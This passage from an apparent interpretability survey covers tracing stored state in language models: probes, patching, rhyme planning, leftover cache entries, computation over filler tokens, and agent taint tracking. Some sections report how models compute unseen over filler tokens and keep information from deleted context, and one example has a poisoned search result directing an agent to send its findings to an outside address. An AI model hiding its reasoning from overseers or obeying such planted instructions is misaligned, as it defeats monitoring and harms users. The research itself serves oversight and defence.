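The usual tool for decoding is a linear probe. The tracer runs the model on many versions of the prompt with different times, records the vector $h$ at the same position and layer, and fits weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

$$\hat y = w \cdot h + b$$

comes as close as possible to the true arrival time $y$. The model itself doesn't change. The tracer then scores the probe on prompts it has not seen:

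$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (y-\hat y)^2}{\sum (y-\bar y)^2}$$

where $\bar y$ is the average arrival time. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than guessing the average every time. For categories, such as rhymes, the probe outputs a probability for each one and the score is its accuracy.

A probe can score highly by computing a value that the model never computed. If the full stop holds the departure time and the journey time as two separate numbers, the probe can add them and decode 12:10 even if the model never does the sum. One control is to fit the same kind of formula to the raw inputs instead of the model's activations. For the arrival time, this control would score a perfect 1, so a successful probe would not be evidence that the model had added the two times.

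Another control is to probe the same network before training, when its weights are still random. Random attention mixes information from earlier positions, and random feed-forward blocks combine that information in many nonlinear ways. A probe with hundreds of coordinates can often reconstruct the target from these combinations.

### The base-digit study

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, applied both parts of the test to a task with known intermediate values. The prompt gives a number $N$, a base $B$ and a digit position $D$, counted from 0 on the right. The model must output that digit of $N$ written in base $B$:

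$$y = \left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B$$

For $N=255$, $B=16$ and $D=1$, the power is 16 and the quotient is 15.94. Rounding down gives 15, and the remainder after dividing by 16 is also 15, so the answer is "15". A model might work through these steps, and each result would be intermediate state that a tracer could look for.

They trained three ten-layer transformers from different random starting points, on numbers up to 999 and bases from 2 to 30. The models got 99.83% of answers right on combinations of number and base held out of training. The test prompts give the number first, then the base, then the digit position, so the digit position's token can attend to all three.

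| Quantity | Where the probe did best (layers counted from 0) | Probe's $R^2$ | $R^2$ from raw inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power, $B^D$ | Digit position, layer 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Quotient, $N/B^D$ | Digit position, layer 2 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| Quotient rounded down | Digit position, layer 2 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| Final answer | Position that predicts the second answer digit, layer 9 | 0.94 | 0.33 |

The raw inputs can't explain these scores, but the untrained networks explain much more of them, because the intermediate values were substantially decodable from those networks too, in some cases almost as well as after training. For the quotient, training closed at most about a third of the gap between the untrained network's score and a perfect one. Even so, someone with only the probe results would probably conclude that the model divides at the digit position and sends the quotient to the output.

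To test this, Darade and Thorat first blocked the two output positions from attending to the digit position in selected layers.

| Layers with the read blocked | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99.8% |
| 0 and 1 | 73.1% |
| 0 to 2 | 55.9% |
| 4 to 9 | 99.8% |
| 2 to 9 | 91.0% |
| 1 to 9 | 35.1% |
| All | 32.1% |

The models relied most on the read in layer 1, which retrieves what the digit position held after layer 0. The quotient was easiest to decode after layer 2, which is later than this read. But it was already highly decodable earlier, so the layer 1 read could still have retrieved it.

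They therefore replaced the keys and values that the outputs read from the digit position, in every layer, with those from a donor prompt, and left the digit position's own residual stream unchanged. Each donor prompt differed from the original in only one input. The table shows what should happen in the example above if the outputs read the quotient from the digit position, and gives the results over all the prompts tested.

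| Donor's difference | Donor's quotient | Expected answer if the outputs read the quotient | Result over all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number is 100 instead of 255 | 6.25 | 06 | Original answer in 100% |
| Base is 10 instead of 16 | 25.5 | 09 | Original answer in 100% |
| Digit position is 2 instead of 1 | 0.996 | 00 | Donor's answer in 99.84% |

A quotient depends on all three inputs, so if the outputs had used one, a different number or base should have changed the answers. The outputs used only the information about which digit to report. Replacing the keys and values in layer 1 alone produced the donor's answer 67.6% of the time, so other layers also carry this information.

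The networks might still have combined the number and base somewhere else before the outputs. To check, Darade and Thorat searched backward from the outputs for attention links whose removal lowered accuracy. The circuits they found kept about 20% of the candidate links, counting each layer separately, and still reached 93.4% accuracy. The number, base and digit position reached the outputs along mostly separate routes. Of the 18 connections between positions found in any of the three networks, 17 appeared in all three. Repeating the search with other thresholds revealed no stable connection that combined the three inputs earlier.

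The output positions may still compute the quotient themselves, since the study did not analyze the computation there. The search finds one sufficient set of links, but others may exist. The models were small, trained on a single task, and given inputs of at most 13 tokens. The study shows that a model can store an easily decoded value at a position and never read it from there, but not how common this is in language models.

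The same design would work for the café prompt. In the donor, the train could leave at 8:40 and take three and a half hours, so that Anna still arrives at 12:10. If the last position reads an arrival time from the full stop, patching in the donor's keys and values there should leave the answer at "No". If it reads only the departure time there and takes the journey time from the original words, the model will add two and a half hours to 8:40, get 11:10 and answer "Yes". A "No" is informative only if a donor with a different arrival time changes the answer. Even then, the model might store the departure and journey times separately at the full stop and add them later.

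### Facts gathered at the end of a name

Language models complete "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle", a word that comes from their weights. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) uses causal tracing to find where in the prompt the fact emerges. Causal tracing is a form of activation patching that corrupts the prompt by adding noise to the subject's token embeddings.

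Over 1,000 statements, the noise lowered GPT-2 XL's probability for the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the vector at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring only the feed-forward contribution at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Later positions therefore used information from that token, but causal tracing doesn't show whether the restored vector held "Seattle" or just an undamaged representation of "Space Needle".

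In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) examined what the model's internal vectors contained by converting them into token scores with the model's own output matrix. They then measured what share of the 50 highest-scoring tokens appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. At the subject's last token, this share rose to nearly half in the later layers. For "Iron Man", the top tokens included "Marvel" and "Stark".

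Stopping the last position from attending to the subject in several neighboring layers cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words, such as "is owned by", cut it by 35 to 45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. The last position apparently receives information about the relation before it retrieves the attribute. But the attention heads that retrieved the attribute often encoded the link between subject and attribute in their own weights, so in "Beats Music is owned by", "Apple" may first appear when the last position reads from the subject, rather than at the subject itself.

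*Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) calls this account canonical, but its claim about position has held up better than its claim about which component is involved. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated the tracing on 17 models. They found that GPT and Llama models relied on early feed-forward blocks at the subject's last token, while Qwen-based models relied more on early attention. Their first check of the Qwen result failed because putting the noisy attention output back barely reduced the effect. The importance of attention became clear only when they removed its output entirely.

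*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports the early site at the subject and a late one at the answer position in all four models it examined. However, *Too Late to Recall* (2025) found only the late site in LLaVA-style vision models, although the language models they were built on had both.

### Sentiment collected at punctuation

A comma has no sentiment of its own, so it is a good place to look for stored state. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) gave Pythia-2.8b, a small open model, stories in which John hates parties, Mark loves them, and both are invited to a gala. The model had to predict whether John feels "excited" or "nervous". They replaced attention values with those from a story with the opposite preferences, and froze the attention patterns so that the model could not shift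 attention away from the altered positions.

| Values replaced | Change in the logit difference |
|---|---|
| Preference phrases and their commas | −75% |
| Phrases only | −38% |
| Commas only | −37% |

The two commas mattered as much as all the words before them. The model relied more on the punctuation when the researchers put irrelevant sentences after each preference. Patching the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of patching the phrases when nothing came in between, and 1.15 times the effect with 22 extra tokens.

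They also tested real movie reviews that the model had classified correctly. Removing the sentiment direction from every token lowered accuracy from 100% to 62%. Removing it only at commas lowered accuracy to 82%, so almost half of what this direction contributed passed through commas. Removing random directions changed the results by less than 1%. Because the intervention removed one known direction, it tested the effect of specific content at a specific position, which replacing a whole vector cannot isolate.

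### Rhymes planned at a line break

In 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku picks a rhyme before it writes the line. As Jacopin (2026) recounts in *Planning or Improvisation?*, after the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break. Suppressing them and adding a feature for "green" changed the final word only when the researchers intervened at the line break. Across 25 poems, adding the feature for a planned word made the line end in that word 70% of the time. This passes both parts of the test, but the researchers found such features in only about half of the poems they examined.

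Results from open models are mixed. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, trained probes to predict the rhyming word, which came about eight tokens after the line break. In ordinary text, a probe predicting the token eight positions ahead did no better than a guess based on word frequencies. In couplets, probes could decode the rhyme at the line break, and in the largest model of each family they did clearly better there than one token later. Ma and Rui then replaced the state at one position, in all layers, with the state from a donor prompt whose first line ended in a different rhyme. The table shows how often the second line then ended in the donor prompt's rhyme.

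| Model | Patch at the first line's last word | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B read the rhyme from the line break. In that model, patching the last word in a single layer stopped working around layer 30, as patching the line break began to work. The line break's effect peaked at 63% in layer 33. The confidence interval is wide (48 to 78%) because the test used five pairs of prompts.

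Path patching traced the transfer to five heads in layers 28 and 30. Replacing the outputs of all five produced the donor's rhyme 57% of the time. Three of these heads put at least 95% of their attention at the line break on the rhyme word, but replacing the outputs of only those three had almost no effect.

*What's the plan?* (2026) steered 23 models by adding a chosen direction to the residual stream. Steering at the last word of the first line could change the rhyme in every model, but steering at the line break worked in only some. The study suggests that even in those models, some information bypasses the line break.

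A model can also plan without storing the plan at the line break. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* found that in models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, but not in those with 0.6 and 1.7 billion, steering rhyme features changed the words leading up to the rhyme more than random sampling does. Ma and Rui saw no use of the line break in Qwen3 models of any of these sizes. Both results can hold if the larger models write toward a rhyme while still reading it from the end of the first line.

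Jacopin shows how a steering test can mislead. In Gemma 2 2B, adding a rhyme word's feature at the line break made that word the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples, but the line's rhyme did not change to match. Someone who checked only whether steering changed the line would have reported that the model was planning its rhyme.

Jacopin then avoided using features by copying the line break's whole state, at every layer, from a donor poem that was identical except for the rhyme word. The cosine similarity between the two states was as low as 0.925 (1 would mean the same direction), so the line break did encode the word. But the new line rhymed with the donor's word in only 11 of 1,260 samples, compared with 4 without the copied state. The experiment could have detected a rate of 1.4%.

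### Addresses and pointers for things mentioned earlier

When a story comes before the question, the model can't know which details it will need. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, studied how Llama 3 70B handles this. In a typical story, Bob fills one container with beer and Carla fills another with coffee, and the question is what Carla believes hers contains. The model goes through these steps:

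1. In layers 20 to 34, the positions of the names and containers hold markers for their order in the story, first or second.
2. In layers 33 to 38, each drink's position holds copies of its owner's and container's markers, which act as an address, together with the drink's own order marker.
3. By layer 34, the last position has matched the name and container in the question to an address and retrieved that drink's order marker. It keeps the marker as a pointer until layer 52.
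4. Between layers 52 and 56, the last position uses the pointer to fetch the word "coffee".

The donor story has new drinks and the characters in the opposite order, so Carla comes first and has tea. Copying the donor's state at the last position after layer 56 changed the answer to "tea" in all 80 cases. Copying it between layers 34 and 52 changed the answer to "beer", which is wrong for both stories. The patch had transferred the pointer "first", and the model used it to retrieve the first drink in the original story.

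They tested the stored addresses separately. When they used a version of the story with its sentences in reverse order and swapped the states at the two drinks' positions in layers 33 to 38, the model named the other drink. They also analyzed Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen2.5 14B.

Another experiment shows how testing one position at a time can miss stored state. Some stories included a sentence about whether one character could see what the other was doing. Patching that sentence alone changed the answer in layers 10 to 23, and patching the question and answer tokens alone changed it after layer 31. In layers 24 to 31, only patching both changed it. Prakash and colleagues infer that the sentence holds an address and the later tokens hold the matching pointer, so changing only one leaves them mismatched.

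In longer lists, an order marker is not enough. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) designed a pair of prompts to separate three kinds of pointer. In the original prompt, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the donor prompt, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. They copied the donor's state at the last position into the original run.

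| What the copied pointer refers to | Answer in the original prompt |
|---|---|
| The second pair in the list | jam |
| The pair containing Ann | ale |
| The word "pie" itself | pie |

In this example, "pie" is also the donor's answer, so the patch might have moved a finished answer instead of a pointer. They ran a separate experiment to rule this out.

All nine models tested, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, used a mixture of the three kinds of pointer. In lists of 20 groups, Gemma 2 2B relied on list position for the first and last groups. For middle groups, list position explained only about 20% of the behavior, because the pointer was imprecise and often led to a neighboring group. A formula combining all three kinds of pointer matched the model's next-token probabilities with 95% agreement. A researcher who tested only two-item stories and found only order markers would therefore have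 the wrong account of longer texts.

### What a taint label would have marked

A yes-or-no label marks every later position, so the table is based on a more selective rule that passes a label along only when a head reads strongly from a labelled position.

| Finding | What the evidence supports | What the label would have marked |
|---|---|---|
| Quotient at the digit position | Storage, but no retrieval of the quotient | Number and base reaching the output through this position, which is false because they use other routes |
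| Causal tracing at a subject's last token | Retrieval of unidentified content | Subject reaching the answer, correctly |
| Attributes at a subject's last token, with reads blocked | Both, though heads may supply part of the answer | Subject reaching the answer, but no source for "Apple" |
| Sentiment at punctuation | Both | Phrase reaching the answer through the comma, correctly |
| Rhyme at the line break in Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma-3-27B | Both | Rhyme word reaching the next line through the line break, correctly |
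| Rhyme at the line break in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B | Storage only | The same route, falsely |
| Order markers in stories | Both, at different positions | Drink reaching the last position by layer 34, long before the word itself arrives |
| Pointers in long lists | Retrieval | Names and items reaching the answer, but not which kind of pointer the model used |

"Apple" has no source because it comes from the weights, which carry no label. The company's name works like the tainted index in a table lookup, so the result should be labelled, but the label shows only that the name selected the fact, not where the model learned it.

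Labelling whole positions also produces the false label for the rhyme in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B. The line break receives information from the rhyme word in these models too, but later positions may read other information from the line break, such as that a new line has started.

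## Following state after its source has left the context

Software that runs a model may delete part of the context mid-task, and some of what the model computed from that part can remain. Whether this matters to an overseer depends on what happens to the cache.

With full attention and an unedited context, the visible tokens and the weights determine the whole cache, so anyone who has both can recompute it, apart from small rounding differences. If the cache for the café prompt holds 12:10, the model has done an unseen calculation using only information the reader also has.

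That changes if the software removes text but keeps cache entries that the model computed while the text was present. Suppose it deletes Anna's first sentence after the model has read the whole prompt. The remaining text gives the closing time and asks whether the café will be open when she arrives, but it doesn't contain enough information to answer. The model computed the entry for "noon" when "9:40" was still in the context, though, so that entry may encode that she arrives too late. Because of the causal mask, only entries after the deleted text can hold information from it.

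Developers may delete entries to save memory. *vToken* (2026) lists several rules for choosing which to keep, such as the most recent, the first few plus the most recent, or those that have received the most attention. The last rule adds an implicit flow because a source can affect which other entries are kept. Recomputing the remaining entries would remove any traces of the deleted ones, but it takes time. *Nacrith* (2026), a text compressor built on a language model, drops the oldest 512 positions when its context exceeds 2,048 and keeps the other entries. This takes about 19 milliseconds on an older graphics card, compared with 693 milliseconds for recomputing them.

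### Retrieval from a rolling cache

DeLise and Cromelin tested whether models can use these leftovers. Their prompts gave a secret code, continued with irrelevant text and then asked for the code. The model's answer was whichever of four candidate tokens it scored highest, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. They compared three conditions:

- **Rolling cache:** The model reads the whole prompt but keeps only the latest 512 cache entries, as originally computed.
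- **Last window:** The model reads only the final 512 tokens and computes their entries from scratch.
- **Full prompt:** The model reads everything under its normal attention rules.

The last-window condition is the important control because it has almost the same visible text as the rolling cache but no information left over from earlier text. The full-prompt condition tests whether the model can do the task at all, and its accuracy was near perfect in the first two experiments.

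The offset is the number of tokens by which the code precedes the start of the final 512-token window. At offset 0, the code is the window's first token. At +1, it has left the window, but the last position can still read its entry because the software deletes the oldest entry only after processing each new token. From +2 onward, the entry has already been deleted.

At +1, all five models scored 100% with the rolling cache, compared with an average of 24.4% for the last window. At +2, the models differed widely. The second experiment used a longer phrase to introduce the code and tested larger offsets.

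| Model | Short phrase, offset +2 | Long phrase, offset +2 | Long phrase, offset +10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 32% | 30% | Near chance |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 47% | 35% | Near chance |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82% | 79% | 56% |
| Mistral 7B | 97% | 95% | 89% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 100% | 98% | 96% |

Each figure comes from 100 trials. Random guessing would get 32 or more right about 7% of the time, so the smallest model's result is weak evidence that it kept anything. The larger models must have used entries at later positions, since the code's own entry no longer existed.

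The second experiment also shows a simpler case of state outlasting its source. At offset 0, the code is still visible but the phrase that identifies it as the secret is not. The rolling cache averaged 95.8% there, and the last window averaged 40.2%. The model had computed the code's cache entry while the phrase was still visible, so the entry probably held both the code and its role.

In the third experiment, the prompt first explained that a secret code would follow a certain marker. The marker and code appeared 32 to 1,024 filler tokens later, followed by more filler. When the gap was at least 512 tokens, the model could no longer read the explanation directly by the time it reached the code. Mistral and Glimmer still did well if the code remained in the cache. Once the code had also left the cache, Glimmer averaged 95.4% for gaps under 512 tokens and 62.9% for longer ones, and Mistral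 averaged 54.2% and 39.9%. The other three models were close to chance for the longer gaps. All these distances are far below the L(W−1) limit, so the architecture does not explain the low scores.

The published designs of Mistral and Glimmer both use sliding-window attention. DeLise and Cromelin suggest that training with a window may teach a model to pass information along, but the five models also differ in size, training data and numerical precision. Choosing correctly among four candidates takes only two bits of information, so the results don't show that anyone could reconstruct the deleted text. A wrong answer also doesn't show that the information is gone, because the model may hold it in a form it can't use for that question.

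### A test for leftover state

The same comparison works for any system that deletes text but keeps cache entries:

1. Run the system until it has deleted the source, and save the cache and the remaining tokens.
2. Compute a fresh cache from the remaining tokens alone, keeping their original position numbers.
3. Ask the same question with each cache and compare the next-token probabilities.
4. Repeat step 1 with a different source of the same length and exactly the same remaining text, and compare the answers from the two saved caches.
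5. Recompute a cache from which nothing has been deleted, to see how large the rounding differences are.

Step 4 is necessary because a saved cache and a fresh one differ in more than the source's content. In the fresh run, for example, the first remaining token is the start of the text and may become an attention sink. The two saved caches in step 4 have the same layout and the same remaining text, so any difference beyond rounding error must come from the deleted source. This is a noninterference test with the deleted text as the secret. If the remaining text includes the model's own output, the tester has to supply the same output in both runs. If the system uses attention to choose which cache entries to keep, the tester has to decide whether to keep that selection the same in both runs or count it as part of the information flow.

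For the café prompt, the tester would delete the first sentence and compare the 9:40 and 9:20 trains. If the saved caches lead to "No" and "Yes", they contain information about when Anna arrives. A fresh cache must give the same answer for both trains because the remaining text is identical. To locate the information, the tester can replace saved entries with fresh ones, a few positions at a time, until the difference disappears.

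Matching answers to one question don't prove that the saved caches hold no information from the deleted source, because another question might reveal some. Recomputing the cache from the remaining text guarantees that, for any later question, the deleted source can affect the cache only through that text.

### Computation over filler tokens

Even in an unedited context, a model may do part of its computation at positions where the text is meaningless. Researchers study this by having the model answer a question without written reasoning, after placing filler tokens, such as dots or the numbers from 1 to 100, between the question and the answer.

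An early study, *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), reported that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler tokens on common benchmarks, but noted that this might not hold for larger models. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) found that using a count to 300 as filler raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 45% to 51% on 907 fairly easy competition problems. Lorem ipsum text worked equally well. The oldest model to improve measurably with filler or repeated questions was Claude Opus 3.

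*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 13 models, and the table shows six of them. The filler was the numbers from 1 to 100.

| Model | Arithmetic, no filler | Arithmetic, filler | Four-digit multiplication, no filler | Four-digit multiplication, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.7% | 91.7% | 65.7% | 72.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% | 57.0% | 71.8% | 81.8% |
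| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% | 61.7% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% | 32.7% | 70.6% | 77.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% | 9.7% | 69.6% | 69.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 98.5% | 100.0% |

The figures for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 are less reliable because their interfaces didn't let the researchers insert the filler into the model's answer.

In another test, the system prompt told Opus 4.5 to answer "N/A" whenever the product was odd. Filler raised its success on odd products from 33.5% to 44.5% without reducing its accuracy on other multiplications. The model had to determine whether the product was odd without writing it, and the filler was the same for every problem, so a person reading the output could not tell whether the model had done this.

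Better accuracy with filler does not prove that the model worked on the question at the filler positions. Baherwani and colleagues blocked the filler from attending to anything before it, so the filler positions could not have held anything about the question. Qwen3-235B still did better with filler on multiplication problems given without examples. The researchers suggest that filler may also help by changing positions or redistributing attention.

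*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Verdun and Marks, 2026) provides the missing evidence for two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. On questions such as the age at which Mozart died plus 93, filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 54% to about 72%. The paper also reports signs that the filler relays information from the question to the answer position. Without filler, the answer position gave up to 15.8% of its attention to the question. With filler, it gave the question 3 to 4% in the same layer and gave the filler 13 to 18%, while the filler attended to the question.

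Researchers tested the relay by pairing questions that differed only in the fact to be recalled, then replacing one question's cache entries at the filler positions with those from the other question. With 100 filler dots, the other question's answer rose from 96th to 11th place among the possible next tokens. It became the model's answer in only 13% of cases, so the rest of the context still had a strong effect.

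A more precise test used questions that add two recalled numbers, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. Brauer and colleagues multiplied the residual stream at each filler position by the model's output matrix to see which tokens it favoured. The first number usually appeared early in the filler and the second later. The sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer, but only when the model got the answer right. They then replaced cache entries from 50 dots of filler:

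| Entries replaced | Rise in the rank of the other question's answer |
|---|---|
| All filler positions | 70 places |
| The 12 positions where the first number was often decodable | 65 places |
| The other 41 positions | 12 places |

This is good evidence of both storage and retrieval, because the positions where the number could be decoded were also the ones that mattered to the answer.

Someone tracing state this way would not need to know the intermediate values in advance. Brauer and colleagues collected the tokens that stood out across the filler positions, compared with other prompts, and gave the top 50 to language-model judges without showing them the question. The best judge recovered the intermediate values in 82 to 94% of correctly answered cases, depending on the task and model. Some of this success came from inferring the values from context. For the two-number questions on DeepSeek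 V3, the judge identified both numbers 82% of the time, and still did so 39% of the time when the researchers replaced those numbers in the list with random ones. The tasks all had intermediate values with simple names, and nobody had trained the models to hide them.

Filler gives a model more positions but not more layers. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) points out that all the extra computation happens in one forward pass, because the filler's content is fixed in advance. Information moves only upward through the layers, so a long chain of dependent steps has to fit within the model's depth, however much filler follows. Written reasoning avoids this limit because the model feeds each new token back in at the first layer.

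Some new designs carry state forward without writing it out as text. *The Temporal Residual* (2026) adds a carried state to existing models as a channel for step-by-step computation. Training with filler raised accuracy by 10 points in models with this state and lowered it in models without it. Setting the state to zero at the filler positions removed the gain. As with state-space layers, tracing only attention reads would miss this channel.

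### Values prepared for later positions

A model can do useful computation at filler positions. In ordinary text, each position also has to predict its own next token, and it may prepare values that only later positions need. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) calls such preparation pre-caching. Later positions might instead simply reuse what an earlier one computed for its own prediction. The study compared normal training with "myopic" training, in which errors at later positions can't influence what earlier positions compute. It found little pre-caching in models the size of GPT-2 but more in larger ones.

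Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, add a third explanation. Let $L_j$ be the prediction error at position $j$, and let $L_j^{\text{sg}}$ be the same error with the training signal blocked at one vector in position $i$. The total signal then splits exactly into three parts:

$$\sum_j \nabla L_j = \underbrace{\nabla L_i - \nabla L_i^{\text{sg}}}_{\text{direct}} + \underbrace{\sum_{j\neq i}\left(\nabla L_j - \nabla L_j^{\text{sg}}\right)}_{\text{pre-caching}} + \underbrace{\sum_j \nabla L_j^{\text{sg}}}_{\text{circuit sharing}}$$

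The direct part rewards the vector for helping to predict the next token, and the pre-caching part for helping predictions at later positions. Circuit sharing happens because every position uses the same weights. A model that learns to compute something at one position may therefore compute it at others too, even where the result isn't useful.

Rofin and colleagues found that a small model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello also represented squares that don't affect which moves are legal next. Both indirect effects, pre-caching and circuit sharing, contributed to these representations. In a simpler task that needs two attention layers in sequence, models without pre-caching failed to learn the solution.

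A value that is useless for the next token may therefore be a side effect of running the same weights at every position. For example, the full stop after Anna's journey time might hold 12:10 only because the weights that compute an arrival time at the last position also run there. This may be one reason models store values that no later computation uses, like the quotient in Darade and Thorat's study.

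How far ahead models prepare also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) compressed the internal state that models had built up before they began to write. For text generated from a simple grammar, this state mainly carried information about the next few tokens. For finding a path through a graph, the state also carried a comparatively large amount of information about later tokens.

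A model's next word sometimes depends on a word it will write later. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, models had to continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an", because the word after it should be "accountant". Qwen3 14B chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it, but the two smallest models always chose "a". Turning off the features for the planned word made "an" less likely, and amplifying them in cases where the model had failed made "an" more likely.

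The study counts this as planning because the planned word shapes the text before it. By that standard, a model that represents "Austin" at "Texas" in "The capital of Texas is Austin" is probably not planning, since "is" would come next anyway. But if a later position reads "Austin" from the "Texas" position, that representation is still stored state that a tracer would want to find.

### State that leaves as text and returns

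When a call to a model ends, the next call may start without its cache. Anything the model still needs must then be passed on as text, such as a note, a database entry or a tool's output. We can read this text but may not be able to tell where it came from. For example, an assistant that reads Anna's travel email might save the note "Café will be shut when Anna gets in" and use it days later to book a table elsewhere. The note doesn't include the email's "9:40" or journey time, so searching for copied text would not link it to the email.

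NeuroTaint, which Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026) present in *Ghost in the Agent*, follows such flows through an agent's logs. It builds a graph of tool calls and saves each item's taint labels alongside the item when the agent writes it to memory. When the agent retrieves the item in a later session, NeuroTaint restores the labels. Retrieval alone doesn't count as a flow. NeuroTaint waits until the agent takes an action that the user has marked as sensitive, then compares the action's arguments with every source the graph connects to it:

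1. It looks for a unique random tag that it attached to the source when the agent first read it.
2. It measures how much text the source and the argument share in the same order, as a fraction of the shorter one, and reports a flow at 0.15 or more.
3. It converts both texts into vectors that represent their meaning and usually reports a flow if the cosine similarity is at least 0.60. For text retrieved from memory, the threshold is 0.85.
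4. It repeats the meaning comparison on small chunks of the source, in case one relevant paragraph is buried in a long page.

These checks look for the source's content in the action. If they find none, NeuroTaint tests for implicit flow. It replaces the source with neutral text such as "No relevant information found" and asks a language model whether the agent would still have taken the action. In one example, a poisoned search result tells an agent to send its findings to an outside address before running any code. The instruction's wording need not appear in what the agent sends, but the agent probably would not have sent anything there without the instruction.

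This resembles the two-run comparison used in patching, but the second result is a language model's prediction of what the agent would have done. That prediction can be wrong, and the confidence given with it is not a calibrated probability. Rerunning the agent several times with each version would be more direct but would take longer.

Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on TaintBench, their own set of 400 scenarios in 20 agent frameworks. Half contain a flow from source to sink. NeuroTaint found 187 of the 200 flows and raised 16 false alarms. FIDES, the label-based controller described earlier, found 108 flows and raised 106 false alarms. The table breaks down the flows by the evidence needed to detect them.

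| Evidence needed | Flows | Found by NeuroTaint | Found by FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact tag | 15 | 100% | 60% |
| Partly copied text | 45 | 100% | 80% |
| Similar meaning | 85 | 88% | 47% |
| Similar meaning in one part of a long source | 15 | 100% | 40% |
| Effect on the decision only | 40 | 92.5% | 42.5% |

The comparison probably makes FIDES look worse than it is. It raised no alarms in four of the frameworks, possibly because of how the researchers connected it, and this accounts for 40 of its 92 misses. Its false alarms reflect a more basic limit, since it treats a path from source to sink as strong evidence that information flowed along it.

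Most of NeuroTaint's misses were flows whose wording had changed several times or that had passed through memory. It did worst on Mem0, a memory system for agents, where it found 7 of 10 flows. Most of its false alarms were outputs on the same topic as the source or outputs the model could have written from general knowledge.

The labels in TaintBench describe the flow each scenario was designed to produce, not what happened inside the model. Most tests used agents built on GPT-4.1 mini. With Claude Opus 4.6, NeuroTaint found 54.7% of the intended flows, down from 93.5%. Cai and colleagues attribute the drop partly to the stronger model refusing to act on planted text, in which case there was no flow to find.

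## Comparing the methods and calibrating how often they miss

The designers of each method chose the tasks they tested it on, so the scores in earlier sections aren't directly comparable. In November 2026, Xu and colleagues ran Sightline and seven other methods on the same recorded model calls. Each method had to identify which of the values that a program had inserted into a prompt reached the output. If a program had filled in the café prompt, a method should report the departure, journey and closing times and leave out Anna's name. The test compares how well the methods trace a source to an output, but not how well they find where the model stored state such as 12:10.

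### How Sightline scores a span

Sightline feeds the recorded prompt and output through the model once and looks at the positions that predict the output's tokens. For each head $h$, it records three numbers about a span:

- the span's average reading mass over those positions, $\bar m_h$
- its largest reading mass at any one of them, $\hat m_h$
- its share of the attention that the head gives to the prompt, $\bar m_h/\pi_h$, where $\pi_h$ is the head's average attention to the whole prompt except the first position

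Suppose a head's attention to a span is 0.01, 0.01 and 0.40 when the model predicts the three tokens of an output. The average is 0.14 and the maximum is 0.40. If the head mostly attends to the first position, and the rest of the prompt, including the span, gets only 0.28 on average, the span's share of that 0.28 is 0.5. The maximum detects a value that the model needs for just one token. The share corrects for heads that mostly attend to the first position.

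A logistic regression then combines the logarithms of these numbers, after rescaling each to a common spread:

$$z = b + \sum_h \left(w_h \log \bar m_h + w'_h \log \hat m_h + w''_h \log \frac{\bar m_h}{\pi_h}\right)$$

Sightline learns its weights from labelled calls. It uses three numbers for each of Qwen3-8B's 1,152 heads, so there are 3,456 weights. Dropping any one of the three numbers made little difference, but averaging the heads lowered the score by at least 6.6 points. Most of the useful information therefore lies in which heads read the span.

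### The calls and their labels

The prompts came from open-source programs. Xu and colleagues trained the methods that need training on 8,105 spans and tested all of them on 4,918 others, from 2,842 call sites (places in a program's code that call a model). These call sites belonged to 2,103 repository families, each a code repository and its copies. No repository appeared in both the training and test sets.

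Xu and colleagues had a language model read the surrounding code and propose a plausible value for each slot in the prompt, because running thousands of other people's programs would have required their passwords, services and users. Three authors judged 95 of 100 of these values plausible. Four open models then answered every prompt: Qwen3-8B, Granite 4.2 3B, Gemma 4 E2B and the hybrid Nemotron 3 Nano 4B.

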